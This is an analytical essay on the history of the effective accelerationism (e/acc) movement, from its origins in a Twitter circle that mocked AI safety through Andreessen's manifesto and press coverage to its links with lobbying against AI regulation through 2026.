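Suppose that in a circle of 100 people, 15 enjoy mocking doomers, 30 are privately worried about AI and 55 don't much care. A popular member makes a good joke about doomers. The 15 repeat it, and many of the 55 like it because it is funny. Most of the 30 say nothing, because objecting would mean talking earnestly in public about the end of the world. A newcomer sees the joke, the likes and no objections, and concludes that clever people don't worry about AI, even though the circle has twice as many worriers as mockers. The newcomer then takes that impression elsewhere.

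Some of TPOT's habits would have helped turn it against AI safety. In the 2022 guide, christineist calls the circle "relatively drama-resistant" and says that criticism and complaints about bad behaviour can get thrown out along with other negativity. One person familiar with the post-rationalists told Burton that their defining maxim might be Sarah Perry's remark that an interesting mistake is better than a boring truth. By that standard, a warning about AI would lose its appeal after enough repetition, even if it was right.

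These habits don't obviously favour one side, though. Mockery is a form of negativity too, and a drama-resistant circle might ignore it. Shear mocked e/acc as readily as anyone mocked doomers, and eigenrobot's joke about the nerd with his studies works just as well against Jezos and his theorem. The best candidate for a reason why the jokes would mainly target AI safety is that so many people in TPOT had left the rationalists or effective altruists. They knew that world well enough to be funny about it, and some were still angry about what they had lost through it, whereas they had no comparable history with accelerationists.

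The worried people already described are not good evidence against the argument either. Shear was a successful founder, and OpenAI's board hired him in November even though he had called himself a doomer in August. Chapman had his own websites and readers. Ridicule is more likely to silence someone with 200 followers hoping to make friends, and hardly anyone would have recorded what that person stopped saying.

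But members might also have been silent because few of them worried about AI to begin with. To tell the difference, a researcher could look for members who kept liking other people's warnings about AI while writing fewer of their own. It would also help to know whether accounts that mocked safety researchers gained or lost mutuals in TPOT. If they lost mutuals, that would suggest members objected to the mockery.

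Mockery of AI safety that became respectable in TPOT in the summer of 2023 could have helped to spread scorn for the field, but it came too late to have helped e/acc form. The nearest thing to a documented case of people being embarrassed by their interest in AI safety is Grimes's story, from March 2023, about party guests who apologised for being interested in interpretability. She didn't say that any of them had learned this embarrassment from TPOT.

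## How far investors, founders and the press made the movement

By late 2023, effective accelerationism (e/acc) had won over several famous investors and company founders, and newspapers were writing about it. Anyone in TPOT who mocked doomers was now competing with people who had far larger audiences. The movement's fame by then is weak evidence of what its first circle on Twitter achieved, so the order of events matters.

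### Growth before Marc Andreessen

Marc Andreessen's conversation with e/acc's founders probably took place on 3 March 2023. The transcript from diyhpl.us has no date, but in it Amjad mentions that an AI model's weights (the numbers that make it work) had appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent "today". Meta's LLaMA leaked there on 3 March.

bayeslord was already describing e/acc as a success. The label had gone viral "very quickly", to the founders' surprise. The likes that Know Your Meme recorded roughly agree. A popular e/acc post was already getting about five times as many in late January 2023, more than a month before the Space, as in 2022, and a joke posted a week after the Space did hardly any better. These are only a few tweets, and Andreessen may have been sharing e/acc posts before he spoke to the founders. But the first growth seems to have come without his public support,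 and the release of ChatGPT is a more likely cause.

E/acc was "viral" but not widely known. Amjad told the same Space that it was "still kind of a nerdy thing" and had no popular image to compete with the killer robot. Five days later Grimes, who had a musician's following that the founders lacked, tweeted her compromise between the camps and got more than three times as many likes as the joke.

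Andreessen told the founders a story about how obscure writers become powerful. In his version, Lenin spent 25 years writing articles that nobody read. Then the German government sent him home on a sealed train with a large amount of gold, to cause trouble for Russia during the First World War. Andreessen warned against "scribblers" and governments that support them. He meant people who write about AI safety, whose ideas he thought European regulators might adopt. But the story of obscure writers gaining a powerful backer also fits the four pseudonymous Twitter accounts, which had just caught a billionaire's attention.

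### The investors' label and the manifesto

In March, Andreessen said he was not sure if he was "a full effective accelerationist". By September, both he and Garry Tan, the president of the startup investor Y Combinator, had "e/acc" in their profiles. In The New Atlantis, Asparouhova also names Chris Prucha, a co-founder of the software company Notion, Ciaran Lee, a co-founder of Intercom, and Jim O'Neill, a science investor and former government official. She says all five had taken an interest and some used the tag. No record of the exact dates has turned up, so it is unclear whether Andreessen led the others or joined them.

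On 16 October 2023 Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" on the website of his firm, a16z. He wrote "We believe in accelerationism" and defined it as deliberately speeding up technological development. He argued that AI could prevent many deaths, and he called the deaths that would result from slowing it down "a form of murder".

Andreessen was also hostile to a wider range of people than e/acc's founders had been. He wrote that society had suffered a "demoralization campaign" for six decades, under names that included "existential risk", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management". bayeslord had made a point of praising reliability engineering, a kind of risk management, and had at least tried to separate safety work from the people who did it. Anyone who met accelerationism through the manifesto would have learned to distrust safety work in general.

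Andreessen does give the founders some credit in the manifesto. He ends it with a list of 56 "patron saints", and the first two are @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord. They come first because the list is alphabetical by first name, with Twitter handles at the top. Being included was still a considerable compliment, because only three of the 56 are Twitter accounts and most of the rest are well-known economists, scientists and writers, including Adam Smith and Ada Lovelace.

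Andreessen may also have borrowed a phrase from Jezos. Jezos told him in March that accelerationists should "embrace the variance", and seven months later Andreessen declared a belief in "embracing variance" in the manifesto. "Techno-capital" is weaker evidence. Jezos used the word constantly, but Andreessen could have taken it from Nick Land, who is also among the manifesto's saints.

Andreessen would probably have written something similar without the founders. Lichtenberg (2023) points out in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* that he had published essays praising technology in 2011 and 2020. According to 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*, from July 2026, he was "only formalizing" a view that had already gained ground among executives and Twitter posters. The founders gave him a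 few phrases and an existing following, and he brought them readers who would not have listened to a Twitter Space.

Andreessen did the same on a smaller scale during the OpenAI crisis that November. Lichtenberg reports that Andreessen reposted a thread in which a company founder, Matt Parlmer, told doomers they had "shot [their] shot". Jezos had replied to Parlmer, advising people to make sure their boards were "e/acc-friendly". Andreessen's followers could find that advice there even if they had never heard of Jezos.

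### How Forbes changed the story

Jezos had 67,100 followers when Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon in early December 2023, according to Studio Dirt. Eighteen months earlier, e/acc's first newsletter had included one of his tweets that had only three likes. No follower counts for the months in between have turned up, so it is unclear how many people followed him before Andreessen's support and how many because of it.

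Forbes had compared recordings of Jezos's voice to identify him, which would hardly have been worth the effort if nobody important had read his account. The investors had probably helped make him worth identifying. Being named then made him better known, because he could appear on podcasts under his own name. By 30 December, Fortune (2023) was covering his opinions on billionaires and the future in space.

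The same article quotes the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein, who had complained in October about "reactionary futurism". Klein argued that treating much of society with "withering contempt" would turn people against growth. Asparouhova counts him among the leading voices for "abundance", a movement to remove the obstacles to building housing, clean energy and much else. E/acc's tone had helped it on Twitter, but was now putting off people who shared many of its goals.

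Once the movement had a famous founder and a famous supporter, writers began to credit them with too much. Tech Policy Press says that Verdon coined "e/acc", but the tweets of 31 May 2022 show that @zestular did. In *P(doom)*, an article in a London student newspaper, Mathur (2026) says that Andreessen and Verdon launched the movement together. Andreessen can't have helped launch it if he was asking the founders nine months later whether he counted as one of them.

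Both mistakes credit someone more famous than the person who did the work. If a few dozen small TPOT accounts had supported e/acc in the summer of 2022, they would be among the first people left out of histories that make these mistakes. Their absence from later journalism is therefore poor evidence that they did nothing.

### Two explanations of its popularity

bayeslord had a simple explanation for e/acc's success. The "latent beliefs" were already there in a lot of people, and the founders gave them a name. Andreessen is a good example, since he had held his opinions for years.

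This explanation is hard to test because anyone can apply it to any slogan that has succeeded. A fairer test would include slogans that failed. Grimes's "a/acc" named the wish to speed up technology while making it safe, which was surely at least as common as the beliefs behind e/acc. It had a famous sponsor and a much better start, but it never caught on in the same way, so giving a popular belief a new name isn't enough.

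Unlike a/acc, e/acc had somebody to laugh at. If that is why e/acc caught on and a/acc did not, the first people to find the joke funny mattered a great deal. Many TPOT members had left effective altruism and would have understood it at once. The founders relied on sympathetic people to "implicitly nod to them from across twitter", and TPOT members could have been among them. TPOT could therefore have played an important part in e/acc's rise, but there is no evidence that it did.

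Asparouhova begins by noting that many of e/acc's supporters didn't work on AI, so the quarrel over AI can't explain why they supported it. She thinks they were tired of being ashamed. In the early 2010s, outsiders loved startups and their young founders. Then rents rose in San Francisco, people protested over commuting, and critics complained that technology was making people lonely and distracted. After the 2016 election, legislators suspected technology companies of having helped Donald Trump win, and employees faced awkward questions from friends and family about what their companies had done.

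Jezos described something similar in a later Space that The New Atlantis quotes. He said a "mind virus" in large technology companies made engineers hate themselves, so he had decided to "make an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes". That ideology could appeal to someone who designed payment software and had barely thought about human extinction.

Asparouhova's explanation fits the people she names, who were nearly all founders or investors, though she chose well-known ones. She is also sympathetic to the movement and presents accelerationism as an "overdue corrective". A less sympathetic writer might have seen more self-interest in investors who wanted fewer rules.

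Her explanation accounts less well for the timing. The shame she describes was at its worst after 2016, and Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison had already offered technologists a respectable form of optimism, progress studies, in 2019. Progress studies attracted researchers and money, but people did not adopt it as an identity on Twitter as they did e/acc. The 2022 crash in venture capital funding, which she also mentions, may be part of the reason, since people who had just lost easy money may have been especially glad to hear that they were heroes.

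If Asparouhova is right, TPOT explains very little of e/acc's growth in 2023, because an engineer embarrassed to work at Google could take up e/acc without knowing any post-rationalists. TPOT might still help explain why a joke by anonymous accounts succeeded where an earnest article in The Atlantic had not. TPOT members were very good at that kind of joke, though many other people on Twitter were too.

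### The movement in 2025 and 2026

One retrospective from 2026 places e/acc's peak in the summer of 2024 and argues that the movement then died because it had succeeded. In its account, being excited about AI had made people feel special, but by 2026 everyone agreed that AI mattered and many disliked what it was doing to their jobs. Readers on LessWrong offered other explanations that year. One thought e/acc had given its members nothing to do except post. That seems a serious weakness, especially compared with effective altruism, whose followers have donations to make and careers to choose. Another expected the philosophy to fade once it had achieved its goal of a technology industry free to build.

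The beliefs may be as common as before even though fewer people use the label. Another LessWrong user argued that anyone who thinks AI is very unlikely to kill us has good reason to want it soon, and that such people are common but seldom discuss it. This closely resembles bayeslord's theory of latent beliefs. If both are right, e/acc's beliefs were widespread before they had a name and survived after people stopped using it.

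Journalists and film-makers continued to feature Verdon after the tag went out of fashion. He appears in *The AI Doc*, a documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell that played at Sundance before opening in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. Roher, who is about to become a father, asks experts whether having a child is a mistake. Most of the early answers are frightening, and his wife worries that he has become too depressed, so he turns to optimists. Verdon and others promise him a future without poverty, disease or global warming. Screen Daily called this a "facile sales pitch" and found Sam Altman much more nuanced.

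A LessWrong writer who had seen the film thought Verdon perhaps got more screen time than any other optimist, and wondered whether many e/accs were left for him to represent. The film is good evidence that Verdon was famous, but not that he had a following.

In July 2026 Verdon gave an interview at Lighthaven, the rationalists' venue in Berkeley. He had blamed LessWrong for making his friends miserable, but he had also said in 2023 that e/accs and effective altruists went to the same parties, and by 2026 he had less of a movement to defend.

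Mathur thinks e/acc returned to the front of the debate in August and September 2026. Mathur cites calls for rapid growth in AI from Trump and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, and a 16 September post from an X account linked to the Department of War, which said the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country". The wording Mathur quotes opposes effective altruism, as e/acc does, but doesn't refer to e/acc. Huang also has a commercial reason to want AI to grow, because Nvidia sells chips. If everyone who wants faster AI counts as an e/acc, the movement was stronger than ever in 2026, but that definition would include many people who had never heard of Beff Jezos.

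### Opposition to AI regulation in Washington

The clearest political descendant of e/acc is Alliance for the Future, a small non-profit in Washington. Its *About Us* page describes its opposition to "the escalating panic around AI" and lists Verdon on its board as a founder of effective accelerationism. Transformer's *Alliance for the Future director Brian Chau* reports that the group campaigned against SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. According to Transformer, the group's appeal to supporters made several false claims, including that the bill could send developers to jail for the "thoughtcrime" of doing AI research.

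One of e/acc's founders helped to govern the Alliance, which fought a California bill. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, but large technology companies and investors had also opposed it, so the Alliance probably had little effect on the result. Chau later stepped down as the Alliance's director.

Andreessen is a link to much larger sums of money. In July 2024 he and his partner Ben Horowitz explained why they were backing Trump. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) recalls that they promised to support any candidate who favoured their "little tech" agenda, meaning policies to help startups. A year later Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a super PAC. (A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates.)

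The people who ran Leading the Future did not come from e/acc. Fortune (2025) reports that one leader, Zac Moffatt, had been a digital director for Mitt Romney's presidential campaign and ran Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm. The other, Josh Vlasto, had worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo, and was a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* traces the staff and tactics of the campaign against AI laws to the earlier campaign for cryptocurrency.

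Andreessen, who called Jezos a patron saint, also helped pay for the fight against AI regulation. He connects e/acc to that fight, but this doesn't show that the fight grew out of e/acc. He held his views before he met the founders, and his firm had money in AI companies that new laws might affect, so he would have had the same reasons to fund a super PAC even if Jezos had never joined Twitter.

The other opponents of regulation had even less need of e/acc. In November 2025 Axios' *AI Infrastructure Coalition launches to push pro-AI policies* (2025) reported the launch of a lobbying group whose members included Andreessen Horowitz, Google, Meta, Microsoft, ExxonMobil and the electricity company Duke Energy. The group, whose executive director was a veteran Republican strategist, supported Trump's AI Action Plan and talked about American jobs and the race with China. Data centres use a great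 deal of electricity, so a power company has a commercial reason to support them whether or not it shares e/acc's beliefs about the will of the universe.

David Sacks, an investor who became Trump's adviser on AI in December 2024, sounded much more like an e/acc. Roytburg (2025) reports that he blamed public distrust of AI on a billion-dollar plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruists. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog very critical of him, sees his influence in the AI Action Plan of July 2025 and in another policy document from March 2026, the month he resigned. He therefore had the power to turn e/acc's complaints into policy.

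But there is no known record of Sacks calling himself an e/acc or crediting its founders, and "doomer" was an ordinary word in the technology industry long before he took office. The nearest thing to a personal link is his investment firm's stake in Replit, which the Revolving Door Project also notes. Replit's chief executive is almost certainly the Amjad who spoke up for e/acc in the Spaces of March 2023. This shows that their world was small, but it doesn't establish where Sacks got his ideas.

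Tech Policy Press argues for a longer line of descent, from Land and Curtis Yarvin through e/acc to Trump's second administration. The link from Land to e/acc is sound, since swarthy quoted Land in the first newsletter. The link from e/acc to the White House is based mostly on a resemblance between the two. Jim O'Neill is one of the few people Asparouhova linked to e/acc who later held high office, but he became deputy secretary of health and was not in charge of AI.

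Some people who wanted faster AI thought accelerationists were bad at politics. In spring 2026, Leicht wrote in *Failing the Future* that "maximalist accelerationism is more luxury belief than policy platform". Leicht argued that supporters of technology had to acknowledge AI's real and perceived risks, or politicians would stop progress altogether. Leicht complained that the camp's "political bruisers" had not learned this.

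Then, in June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that executives who had backed Trump's deregulation now thought his improvised controls were worse than anything Joe Biden had proposed. 404 Media wrote in a headline that accelerationists had got a "decel president", and Techdirt concluded that the investors had only ever wanted access and power.

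Less than three months later, Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, wrote about Trump's "accelerationist AI doctrine" and called the alliance between his movement and Silicon Valley a durable "marriage of convenience". Both descriptions can be right, because an administration can oppose general rules for AI and still order a particular company to withdraw a particular model. The June controls were closer to what bayeslord and Jezos had feared in 2023 than to anything they had asked for. Bayeslord had worried about governments deciding who could train AI, and Jezos about officials who look for an industry's most sensitive point and press on it.
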